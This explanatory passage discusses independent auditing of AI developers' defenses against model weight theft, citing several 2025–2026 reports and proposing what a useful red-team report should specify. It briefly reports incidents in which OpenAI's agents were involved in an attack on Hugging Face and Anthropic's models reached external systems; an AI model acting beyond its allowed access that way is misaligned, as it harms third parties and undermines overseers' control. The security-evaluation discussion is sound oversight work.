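RUSI (2026) includes a model's security posture in its definition of third-party evaluation. However, Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside assessment mostly covered model capabilities, and they knew of no established precedents for assessing a company's internal processes or risk culture. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", but credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

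Among the documents published in 2025 and 2026, the ISO/IEC 27001 certificates come from outside auditors but mostly cover commercial products. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections and a section of its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy do cover weight theft, but both are the company's own accounts. When it activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said it would keep improving its egress controls and its defenses against more sophisticated insiders, which suggests that it didn't consider either finished.

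METR's outside review of the Hugging Face attack examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, not how well OpenAI guards its weights. Anthropic has announced plans for an independent METR review of its own incidents, in which models also reached external systems.

A customer or regulator who wants evidence about weight theft should ask for something more specific than "an independent audit". A useful report would state which attacker the testers imitated, where they started, how long they had, which sites and methods were off limits, and how close they came to a complete copy of the weights.
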